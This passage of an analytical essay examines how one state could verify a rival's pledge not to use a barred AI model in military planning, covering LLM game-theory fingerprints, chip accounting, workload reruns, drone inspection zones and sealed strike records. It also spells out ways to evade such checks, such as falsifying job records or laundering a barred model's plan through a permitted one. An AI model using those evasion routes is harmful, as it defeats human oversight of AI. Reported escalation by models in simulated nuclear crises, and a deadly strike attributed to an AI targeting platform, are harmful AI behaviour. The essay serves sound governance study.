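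A fingerprint in their study consists of four probabilities, each the chance that a player cooperates after one of the four possible results of the previous round. For example, a forgiving player often cooperates even after being exploited. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, the models' fingerprints differed clearly. Google's Gemini punished defectors and exploited opponents who were too trusting, OpenAI's models kept cooperating, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive.

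But Gemini's play depended heavily on how long it expected the game to last. It cooperated 85% of the time when each round had a 10% chance of being the last, but only 2% of the time when the chance was 75%. OpenAI's model became slightly more cooperative under the same change, which suggests that models may differ more reliably in how they react to circumstances than in how they usually play. A would have to watch B in several kinds of crisis to see how B's behaviour changes with circumstances.

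Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, found a similar pattern in 21 simulated nuclear crises between newer models. He called Claude Sonnet 4 a "calculating hawk", Gemini 3 Flash "the madman" and GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde", the last because it escalated much further when a crisis had a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's highest level in a game was typically 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. An analyst who had studied it only in crises without deadlines would have badly misjudged what it would do under one, as its opponents in the simulation did.

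Models' habits also change between versions. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models made 826,990 decisions across 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the company behind a model predicted its cooperation better than the model's size or generation did. But among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over a few releases, while among Google's faster models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Reference samples that A built in 2025 could therefore point to the wrong company a year later. The models also played much more alike in competitive games, which are closer to war planning than games about cooperation are.

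The wording of the question also matters. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), all eight models became more aggressive when the researchers framed a scenario around coercion. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that the language of the game affected decisions more than which model was used. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rerunning the same crisis prompt changed the decision. A would not know how B's officers had worded their questions, and even with the same wording, A might get a different answer from the same model.

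### What would survive an officer's editing

The models in these experiments made their moves in the game directly. In B's headquarters, an officer would read the AI's advice before acting on it. Probably little of the model's fingerprint would remain after that, though the studies don't show how much.

The officer would remove the wording first. Solopova and colleagues found that all six models justified their choices mainly in terms of stability, cooperation and managing risk, and reasoned little about how to defeat an adversary. A staff paper that argued for an invasion in those terms might look odd, but a competent officer would rewrite it in the general staff's style. The recommended action would be more likely to survive the rewrite, because it is what B wanted from the model. But A can learn least from the action, because there are so few such actions.

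Even without editing, identifying a fingerprint requires a lot of data. To measure one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's four probabilities to within ten percentage points, A would need to see B respond to the same situation about a hundred times. An officer who sometimes overruled the model would make the result less reliable.

Officers could let through a habit of the AI's that they don't notice or that they share. Payne's models could make concessions in eight ways, from a token gesture to surrender, but never did in 21 crises, even when losing. If B's model has the same habit, B might fight on where its own diplomats would once have offered terms. But governments at war often refuse to make concessions even when they aren't using AI, so A could not treat stubbornness as proof of AI use.

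A could still use weak signs to decide where to look more closely, as chess officials use Regan's screening test to decide which players to watch. If B's planning suddenly became faster and more consistent, or its propaganda changed style within a week, A could direct its spies at the offices responsible, where they might find an account, a log or a talkative officer.

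## Accounting for the computing that AI needs

Everything B's model does, from breaking into a power grid to writing a page of strategic advice, requires computer hardware. Most research on verifying AI agreements therefore focuses on monitoring the hardware instead of the operations. A model's files are easy to copy and hide, but the chips that run the best models cost tens of thousands of dollars each and come from a few factories. If A knew where all of B's chips were and what each had been used for, it would have much less need to catch B's hackers or guess where B's plans came from.

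Researchers developed this approach mainly for the training of new models and for AI services with huge numbers of users. B's secret use might be far smaller than either, so A needs to know the smallest operation the approach could catch.

### Four claims and six layers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into four claims. B first declares, in confidence, which large groups of AI chips it has and what it used them for. A then checks that B ran the work it declared, that this work kept to the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that B has no other large group of chips. If all four claims are true, B can't have broken the rules on a large scale.

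B only has to get past one of these checks to cheat. Suppose A would find a hidden data centre 90% of the time but would notice undeclared work in a known one only 20% of the time. B would then do its secret work in a known data centre, so A's chance of catching it would be about 20%.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims alone. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, *network taps* that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which need little new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that a cheat could get around the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems.

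### Following chips from the factory

The simplest check is to count chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose starting at the fewer than twenty plants that make leading AI chips. Inspectors would register each chip there and record every sale. At the data centre, they would check a random sample of chips against the register and use cameras and guarded exits to detect any removal of chips.

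This would reveal missing chips, though not what the remaining chips were being used for. It requires B to let inspectors into its data centres, but it needs no new technology. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, says that inspections could begin almost immediately.

The chips already in use are a bigger problem, because nobody registered them. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.) The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total. If A and B began a register tomorrow, each would have to trust the other's first declaration or spend years checking it.

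### Why MIRI would not rely on finding secret data centres

A could also look for B's data centres without B's permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes how satellites might spot cooling units and deliveries of equipment, and how infrared cameras might detect the heat from a data centre. Data from the electricity grid, which A might have to steal, could show roughly how much computing a site does. States already have most of these tools. But B could put the site underground, pump its heat into a lake, or build it inside a power plant, where heavy electrical equipment looks normal.

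Scher and Thiergart would use these methods but rely mainly on tracking chips, for three reasons. First, developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites, so a run that needs 100,000 chips could use twenty sites with 5,000 each. A site of that size draws about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Roughly 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a small AI site could be hidden among many ordinary ones.

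Their second reason is that most data centres do little AI work. A search for suspicious buildings would often lead inspectors to B's classified government networks, where B would least want them and where there might be no AI chips. Their third reason is that few factories make the chips, so inspectors can start counting there. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings might work if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips mattered.

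The first argument is about training, but it is even stronger for secret use of a finished model, because B wouldn't need twenty sites, or even one whole site.

### Chips that report where they are

A chip could help prove its location. Servers in known places would send it a message and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret digital key so that no other machine could reply in its place.

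This would show A that a registered chip had left its declared region, without an inspector's visit. Scher and Thiergart expect it to take two to four years. Some current chips, including the H100, already contain the necessary key, but a well-resourced state might be able to extract it and use it to send false replies from another machine. The method is also imprecise. It might show that a chip is in B's capital, but not whether it is at the hospital or with the general staff, since both could be there.

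Other security features could in principle reveal much more. A chip could sign a certificate stating which model produced an answer from what input, which is close to what A wants to know. *Confidential computing*, a feature of some current chips, also lets a chip run a test on secret data and release only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic.

Baker and colleagues doubt that such features would withstand an attack by a government, and point out that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip in 2020. If the features in today's chips prove too weak, the solution may be to replace the chips. By their figures, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

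### Taps, sensors and missing chip-hours

A and B could instead leave the chips unmodified and attach separate devices that both sides had examined. A network tap would record samples of the data moving between chips, and inspectors would check whether the samples matched the work B had declared. This would require access to B's data centres and to either unencrypted traffic or the key to decrypt it. The most thorough taps would also require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips.

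A cheaper network check would limit the connections themselves. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow links would make it impractical to train a large model across many groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code, and existing technology would need only small changes. But they chose a limit that still lets ordinary text through, which would include a war plan.

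Sensors would support a kind of bookkeeping. A meter on each server shows how long its chips were running, and inspectors calculate how long the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (chip's top speed per hour × share of that speed achieved)

If the meters show many more chip-hours than this, B may have been doing something else. The weak point is the last term, because real programs never reach a chip's top speed. Suppose inspectors assume that B's programs run at 50% of top speed. In a data centre with 1,000 chips, an honest B whose programs run at only 47.5% will appear to have 50 chips' worth of time missing, just as if they had run at 50% and B had secretly used 50 chips. With 10,000 chips, an error of a quarter of a percentage point in the assumed speed is enough to hide 50 chips.

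Inspectors could assume a higher efficiency to make cheating harder, but they would falsely accuse honest operators more often. Baker and colleagues suggest helping operators make their programs more efficient, which would shrink the gap. They also note that small deployments could still go undetected within the sensors' margin of error.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

The remaining method tests whether B did what it declared. B keeps a record of each job, including the model, the input and the output, and deposits a hash of the record. Later, inspectors choose some jobs at random and rerun them on computers that both sides trust. The same model can answer the same question slightly differently from one run to the next, so the comparison has to allow for small differences. If the results differ by more than that, the declaration was false.

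This is the most useful technical check for the pledge, because it can test which model B used. If B says that a permitted model wrote a document but the barred one did, the permitted model probably won't reproduce the document.

It also demands the most from B, because the records would contain some of B's most sensitive secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that A and B would build and guard together. B's records would enter it encrypted, and the centre would run agreed tests on them and release only the verdict. Scher and Thiergart think rerunning training in this way is one to five years off, and rate its feasibility as only medium.

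Sampling catches frequent lying much better than rare lying. If inspectors rerun 1% of the jobs and B has falsified 100 of them, the chance that at least one falls in the sample is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If B has falsified only one, the chance is 1%. B may need only one job to produce a war plan, and it could also leave that job out of its records. Inspectors would then have to notice the missing chip time, which might be a few minutes for one document.

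B could even pass the test with a true record. It could have the barred model write a plan on an undeclared computer, then paste the plan into a permitted model and ask it to improve the wording. The rerun would match the record. An inspector allowed to read the input would see a finished plan, but couldn't tell whether the barred model had written it.

### How soon this could be ready

The Oxford and MIRI reports give different impressions of how soon verification could work. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that this should be possible after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to very soon.

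Much of the difference comes from what each report assumes. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments so worried about AI that they let inspectors in, and physical access can often make up for missing technology. They also concentrate on large training runs. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty may also have to cover. Their assumption is much closer to the position of A and B, who might let inspectors count chips at a commercial data centre but would resist letting them read military prompts.

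The Oxford report is more optimistic about separate monitoring devices, which it says could take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install. Scher and Thiergart estimate that one such design would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and fit to existing chips. Baker and colleagues warn that precise monitoring might require millions of devices, one for every chip. The longer estimates look safer, since the devices would have to withstand a government that had plenty of time to study them.

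The reports also differ on how much to rely on human sources. Baker and colleagues count staff interviews and whistleblowers as full layers of verification, while Harack and colleagues would not let an agreement depend on them alone. For covert use, Harack and colleagues are probably right, because so few people need to know about it.

### How many chips secret use needs

A can estimate the size of B's operation from the amount of text its agents produce. Models write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and one chip can serve many agents at once. So:

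chips needed = agents × tokens per second per agent ÷ tokens per second per chip

Suppose B runs 1,000 hacking agents day and night, each producing 50 tokens a second, and each chip can produce 1,000 tokens a second in total. Together the agents produce 50,000 tokens a second, so B needs 50 chips. Scher and Thiergart give a figure of 6 megawatts for 5,000 H100s. At that rate, 50 chips would draw about 60 kilowatts, as much as 55 American homes.

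Both speeds are assumptions, and real speeds vary a lot with the model and the chip. If each chip produced only 100 tokens a second, B would need 500 chips. The GTG-1002 hacking campaign gives a rough check on the scale. It peaked at several requests a second. If that was five requests, each with a 500-token answer, the campaign would have needed 2,500 tokens a second, which two or three chips could produce at the original speed.

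For a single adviser, the formula gives a twentieth of a chip. That is too low, because the whole model has to fit in memory even if only one person is using it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so B would need at least 13 chips, which would take two ordinary servers.

Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 chips were about a third of China's total implies a national stock of roughly two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If B had the same number, the comparison would look like this:

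| Secret use | Agents | Chips | Power | Share of B's chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser to the general staff | 1 | 13 | 16 kW | 1 in 150,000 |
| A large hacking team | 1,000 | 50 | 60 kW | 1 in 40,000 |
| Mass hacking or propaganda | 100,000 | 5,000 | 6 MW | 1 in 400 |
| The same on a national scale | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 60 MW | 1 in 40 |

The shares are probably smaller by now. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, and B's secret operation would not have to grow with it.

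Outsiders know the size of a national stock far less precisely than this. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's stock from the demand for AI there, which requires a guess at how much of the total is in use at any moment. It assumes 20%, within a range of 10 to 30%. Changing that guess by one percentage point changes the estimate by roughly 186,000 H100-equivalents, more than 3,000 times what the hacking team needs.

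Trade records have the same limitation. Epoch AI noticed that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, a gap consistent with large-scale smuggling. At $30,000 each, 50 H100s would cost $1.5 million, about 0.05% of that gap.

B might not need to smuggle chips, because it could buy consumer graphics cards in shops. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful of these cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, and a register of AI chips might leave them out. The cards have less memory, so B would need more of them to hold a large model.

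### What chip accounting could catch

Chip accounting has a fair chance of exposing the operations in the last row of the table. Fifty thousand chips would need 60 megawatts of power and either a large building or many smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart think even a search for buildings might succeed at roughly that size. If B instead used chips it had already declared, it would have to explain what one chip in forty was doing.

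The third row is harder. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers thousands of high-end chips working for several months. An operation with 5,000 chips is large enough, but a crisis may not last that long. If B ran 100,000 agents on them for one week before an attack, it would use 840,000 chip-hours. Even 2,000 chips running for two months would use 2.9 million, so B's attack could fall below the limit despite its size. Inspectors might also see the records too late, because B would probably insist on a delay to protect its current plans.

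No method that compares totals can detect the cases in the first two rows, as Baker and colleagues largely accept. They exclude small-scale use from their scheme, partly because checking it would mean intruding on ordinary computers, and they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous without running at scale. They also warn against judging a country by the AI products it offers the public, because this would reveal nothing about non-public deployments, such as those for cyber attacks or disinformation.

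Chip accounting can still make a small operation harder. If A's inspectors watch every large data centre, B has to move its model to a small site or disguise the work as something else, which takes time and involves more people who might reveal it. But 13 chips fit in one room of the general staff's headquarters, and inspectors would have to enter the building to find them.

### Keeping the model in one place

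A may be able to verify small-scale use without finding every chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip security or network taps might show that a model never leaves a set of monitored machines. Every copy would be encrypted, and only those machines could decrypt it. The barred model would not run anywhere else, so A would no longer need to search B's whole country for a few servers. A could concentrate on the monitored machines, where every use would leave a record.

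Scher and Thiergart also recommend keeping a model's files in a few secure data centres, which they say may be the only chance to monitor inference. The protection has to begin during training, before anyone can make a stray copy. It also has to work against the government that owns the building, which is harder than keeping out thieves. They expect security this strong to take many years.

A and B are too late to do this for the models they already have. Each could move its known copies into a monitored site and wipe the old machines, but neither could prove that no officer had kept a copy on a disk. They can't control open-weight models for the same reason. The method works better for a pledge about future models, because A and B could agree to train each new model inside a monitored site and keep it there until it passed their test.

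### Where things stand in late 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow AI progress deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatories and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked with the White House about building such tools.

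Existing projects are small. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot system that reruns declared work, using network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers, while a government-funded team tries to defeat those methods and publishes the results, including failures. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both projects, and is also an appeal for more work in the firm's own field. No government has used such a system to check a rival's data centres, and a test on a few racks can't show that the system would work on millions of chips whose owner wanted it to fail.

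The July letter is also about the pace at which companies develop new AI, so a tool built for it might only have to show that chips are not training new models. That would not be enough for A. Amodo also hopes to make it possible to check that the model running on a particular set of chips has passed agreed tests. This is much closer to the pledge between A and B, but it would cover only the chips that B had agreed to connect.

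## Inspecting command systems and proving that people decided

B could try to show A who makes its decisions by letting inspectors see how orders reach its weapons or by keeping records of who approved each strike. Knowing where B's chips are would not tell A this. If B is keeping the pledge, it has a good reason to offer this evidence, because A may otherwise assume that B is breaking the pledge and start using its own barred model.

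### Opening one part of a machine

Mittelsteadt designed a way to inspect military machines such as drones without seeing most of what is inside them. Experts had often assumed that an inspector would need to read all of a drone's software, since an AI that controlled the weapon could hide anywhere in it. Armies would be very unlikely to allow that. Mittelsteadt's inspectors look only at the parts that fire the weapon and at whatever can send those parts a command:

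1. The two sides agree which functions people must control. For a drone, the obvious one is firing.
2. The drone's owner puts the parts that carry out this function in a *verification zone*, which inspectors may examine. Everything else, such as the operating system and the fuel management, goes in *quarantine zones*, which stay closed.
3. Inspectors assume that every closed zone contains AI, whether or not it does.
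4. The owner builds a *checkpoint*, a short program that screens every instruction entering the open zone and blocks any from a source that lacks permission. Alternatively, the owner leaves out the wiring that would connect the zones.
5. Inspectors trace where a command to fire can come from. If it can come from a closed zone, they can't rule out AI control. If it can come only from a person's controls in the open zone, the drone passes.

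In B's headquarters, the critical function might be sending a launch order. Inspectors would examine the network that carries these orders, but not the planning computers or intelligence databases. If they found that only an officer's console could send an order, A would know that no AI could launch an attack through that network by itself. American and Chinese leaders have said they want something close to this.

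It does much less to verify the pledge, because the officer may be typing in targets that the barred model chose on a computer in a closed zone. Mittelsteadt even allows for a "centaur" checkpoint, which lets an AI pass target coordinates to the weapon but blocks it from giving any command to fire. B could put its planners' computers in the open zone too, but planners need maps, troop lists and intelligence reports from all over the government. B would have to open all those sources to inspection, or the inspectors would have to presume that AI had shaped the plan.

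Mittelsteadt concedes that the parts of many existing machines are too closely connected to separate. He also concedes that checkpoints could slow a machine down and that greater openness makes a machine easier to hack. He expects armies to adopt the design gradually as they build new systems.

### Looking for AI chips and altered software

If B won't let anyone read its code, inspectors could open the machine and look for chips designed to run AI. This reveals fewer secrets than reading the code, since a chip's design is hard to see with the naked eye. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, considers the absence of such a chip strong evidence that a captured drone could not act autonomously. Mittelsteadt is more cautious because ordinary processors can also run AI and, though usually slower, may be fast enough for a small drone. He would use the check only to decide which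 machines need a closer look. The check would be almost useless in an office, because many laptops now contain AI chips and a computer without one can still display answers from a model running elsewhere.

B could also change the software as soon as the inspectors left. To detect this, the inspectors could keep a hash of the code they had inspected and compare it with a new hash on their next visit, or fit a device that hashes the code regularly and broadcasts the result. Mittelsteadt notes that somebody might find a flaw in the hash function and make altered code produce the old hash, though he thinks this is immensely improbable with the best functions. Routine updates would probably cause more trouble, because each one would change the hash and inspectors would have to examine the code again.

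Mittelsteadt's last check uses *Van Eck radiation*, the electromagnetic signals that computers give off as they run. A sensor would learn the patterns that the inspected software produces and raise an alert when it detected an unfamiliar one. The sensor would not need to read the code. In research funded by the Pentagon, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time. But the signals change as circuits wear out, and power lines and radar jammers can disturb them. Mittelsteadt also wants researchers to study how well the method works on AI models, whose signals may vary with the data they process. Even a perfect sensor would detect only new software, so it would miss a new question to a model that B already runs. B would also hesitate to allow A's sensor in its headquarters, since spies can use the same signals to steal information.

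### The sealed record of one strike

*Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed checking after a particular attack whether a person had ordered it. It gave up on proving in advance that a weapon cannot act alone, because the same drone can attack by remote control or by itself, and changing from one to the other may take only a software switch.

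Suppose A has accepted the scheme and sends a drone to destroy a bridge in B. At 14:02 the bridge appears on the screen of a control console. The operator and the commander have each inserted a personal electronic key, and the weapon needs both keys to work. The console records what is on the screen, the commands it receives and a video of the operator's hands. At 14:03:05 the operator gives the command to fire. A device called a *glass box*, whose design both sides know, stores the time and a hash of the record and immediately sends them to a second glass box on the drone. At 14:03:07 the drone fires the missile, and its glass box stores that time with a hash of the drone's own data.

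A keeps the full records. An international inspectorate collects only the times and hashes.

Later, B alleges that an AI carried out the attack. In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) would have the inspectorate wait until the records no longer matter to the fighting, though probably not much longer than a year. A then hands them over, and matching hashes show that A has not altered them since the strike. The timestamps show that the command came before the launch, and the copy on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with that console. If A can't produce a matching record, it has failed to show that a person gave the order.

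This is good evidence that a person approved the strike. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it's difficult to prove which person, and an officer could presumably lend a colleague the key. A might also stage the scene in front of the camera, and the hash wouldn't reveal this because it only shows whether the recording was changed afterward. Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to systematically study ways of cheating.

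The record can't show that the commander wasn't following an AI's advice. Gubrud and Altmann's rules require commanders to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment", but if a barred model had recommended the bridge that morning, the video of the commander's hands on the controls would look the same. Even if A sealed a longer record that included every file the commander had opened that week, a colleague could have passed on the model's advice in conversation.

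Human approval of a strike can mean little if the people involved defer to an AI. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, describe an American strike on February 28, 2026, in which a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Citing a Military Times investigation, they say the likely cause was that an AI-driven targeting platform had used old data that listed the school as a military compound, and that the people involved had in effect deferred to the platform. A sealed record of such a strike could still show an authorised officer giving a valid order.

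Many records examined together can reveal more than a single record. Altmann would look for reactions that seem too fast for people and for attacks that would have needed an unrealistic number of operators. Suppose A's records show that five commanders approved 60 strikes in ten minutes. Each strike got an average of 50 seconds of a commander's time, enough to look at a picture but hardly enough to work out why the target mattered. Inspectors could reasonably infer that the commanders were accepting recommendations, but they still wouldn't know whether these came from a barred model, a permitted one or a staff officer who had prepared them the night before.

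In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that routine inspections and national intelligence, added to after-the-fact checks, should be enough to make cheating not worth the risk. This is more plausible for autonomous weapons than for covert advice from AI, because an army has to develop and test such weapons on a scale that is hard to hide, while a general can start taking a model's advice within hours.

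### Why an honest government may refuse inspectors

Inspectors who see enough to clear B may also see enough to help A defeat it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this conflict between transparency and security is the main obstacle to arms control. Their mathematical model also has an A and a B, where A does the monitoring and B may secretly arm. If τ is the chance that A notices B arming, a deal that relies on inspection needs:

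minimum for transparency ≤ τ ≤ maximum for security

If inspection falls below the minimum level, B expects to gain by cheating. If it rises above the maximum, A learns so much about B's weaknesses that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. A stronger temptation to cheat raises the minimum, and secrets near whatever A must inspect lower the maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, no level of inspection works, even though a deal would spare both sides an arms race or a war.

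If inspections revealed nothing of military value except cheating, a deal would always be possible in the model, however much B could gain by breaking it. B could let A see everything, so A would know at once if B began to arm. A would be no worse off than without a deal, and both would save money as long as B complied.

Coe and Vaynman draw some of their evidence from Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstruction happened at sites connected with Saddam's safety, such as his palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons work and guarded him. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, he and his officials discuss the danger that the inspectors' latest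 request would pose to the regime. Senior American officials took the refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had, a condition its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

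The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can reduce the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty allowed much narrower access. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

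These cases show that leaders worried about what inspectors would see, but not that this worry mattered most. Wan and colleagues give politics a larger role. They studied 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a time when both sides feel very vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman disagree, holding that sufficient monitoring makes trust unnecessary. Their theory does not easily explain the years after 2000, when better satellites should have made agreements easier to reach.

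For A and B, the conflict between inspection and secrecy is about as severe as it could be. The missile inspectors could work from a factory gate, but the best proof of B's innocence would be in its draft war plans. In that respect, B's headquarters is more like one of Saddam's palaces than a missile factory.

### Why AI is an especially hard case

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies 24 military technologies to explain why states manage to limit some and not others. It examines how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and the economy use it. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they are likely to see more unrelated secrets when a country uses the technology widely.

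| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several agreements | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspections or tightly limited ones |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones and recent satellites: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and whose inspection could expose other secrets. Anti-satellite weapons, which Washington and Moscow tried to limit three times between 1978 and 1989, are an example. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Reagan administration acknowledged in a report that inspections could in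 principle show whether a spacecraft was a weapon, but judged that they might reveal too much about other American space systems.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone. B's headquarters fits their description well, since a barred model looks much like a permitted one and the staff may use AI for almost everything. A pledge covering only the network for nuclear launch orders might have better prospects, because inspecting it would reveal less about the rest of B's forces, although what it revealed would be extremely sensitive.

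They suggest that states limit what armies do with such technologies rather than which ones they possess, even though a victim could then respond only after the damage was done. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme follows this approach by examining an attack instead of the drone's software. An army also acts when it takes a model's advice, but A can't observe that from outside.

### Letting a program do the inspecting

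A neutral inspectorate can reduce the conflict by doing the inspections itself and reporting only whether B complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides would have to trust the inspectorate to be impartial and to keep out spies, which the inspectors in Iraq failed to do.

A program might be easier to trust than a human inspector. In *AI Verification: Infrastructure for Prosperity, Governance, and Peace* (2026), Ben Harack, who co-wrote the Oxford report on verification, points out that inspectors remember what they see, whereas both sides can check a program's code to make sure it reveals only the result they agreed on. A program can also hide A's test questions from B, so B can't prepare answers in advance. Harack thinks existing secure chips are good enough for checking commercial AI, but for state secrets he prefers the neutral data centre that the Oxford report proposes.

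If B let such a program search its planning staff's records for any use of a barred model, and A learned only "yes" or "no", B could safely accept much closer monitoring. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this raises the maximum for security. But the program can search only the records that exist. If a planner had consulted the model on a private phone, B's records would contain no trace of it, and A would receive a "no".

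### Demanding an inspection

A may suspect a building that B has never opened to anyone. A *challenge inspection* lets one state require another to admit international inspectors to a place the first state chooses. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX. Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, members have this right but should first try to resolve their doubts by consultation whenever possible.

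By 2021, 24 years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, no member had requested a challenge inspection. The United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention but had not asked for an inspection. In April 2018, an American-led coalition bombed Syria a week after a chemical attack in Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have demanded an inspection instead. The Arms Control Association (2021) has urged members to set a precedent.

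Andersson Sundén and his colleagues observe that states don't request these inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. An accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the violation, which can make the next one harder to detect. And if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. This risk would be particularly serious for A, because B could wipe a few servers before the inspectors arrived. The chemical convention also lets the host protect its secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers. Inspectors can still test a room for nerve agent after that, but they would have little chance of finding a barred model.

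Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose triggering inspections automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. A new international organisation would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an anomaly in the use of computing power could set off an inspection. They favour a permanent organisation partly because its findings are harder to dismiss as political. In the treaties they studied, inspectors from such organisations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to check each other.

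Their triggers are better at detecting large operations than covert advice, since a single AI adviser to B's general staff would barely affect B's electricity use. A and B could add triggers based on the command system itself, such as a strike with no matching hash, a glass box that stops reporting, or a change in inspected code that B had not announced. Broken equipment would also set off each of these triggers, so both sides would have to accept some inspections that found only equipment faults.

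They would also need inspectors who understand AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the existing chemical weapons inspectorate lacks a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid its dues, according to Deutsch (2026) in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

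B can refuse to let inspectors into its headquarters even if the inspection was triggered automatically. It might be hiding a banned model or protecting a lawful plan for defending its northern border. A would have to judge which was more likely, and Iraq shows that a government may turn inspectors away even when there is nothing left for them to find.

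## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to accuse

If B turns the inspectors away, A has to decide with the evidence it already has. That might be machine-like commands on A's power grid, a defector's account of B's planning office and a sudden speedup in B's decisions. None of these proves a breach. A's analysts have to estimate the probability of a breach, and A's leaders then have to decide whether it is high enough to act on.

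### From an alarm to a probability

Suppose A has an indicator that flags 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of the cases in which B kept the pledge. It has just flagged one of B's operations. The chance that B broke the pledge depends on both of these rates and on the *base rate*, which is how common breaches are before A considers this evidence, so A can't assume the chance is 80%.

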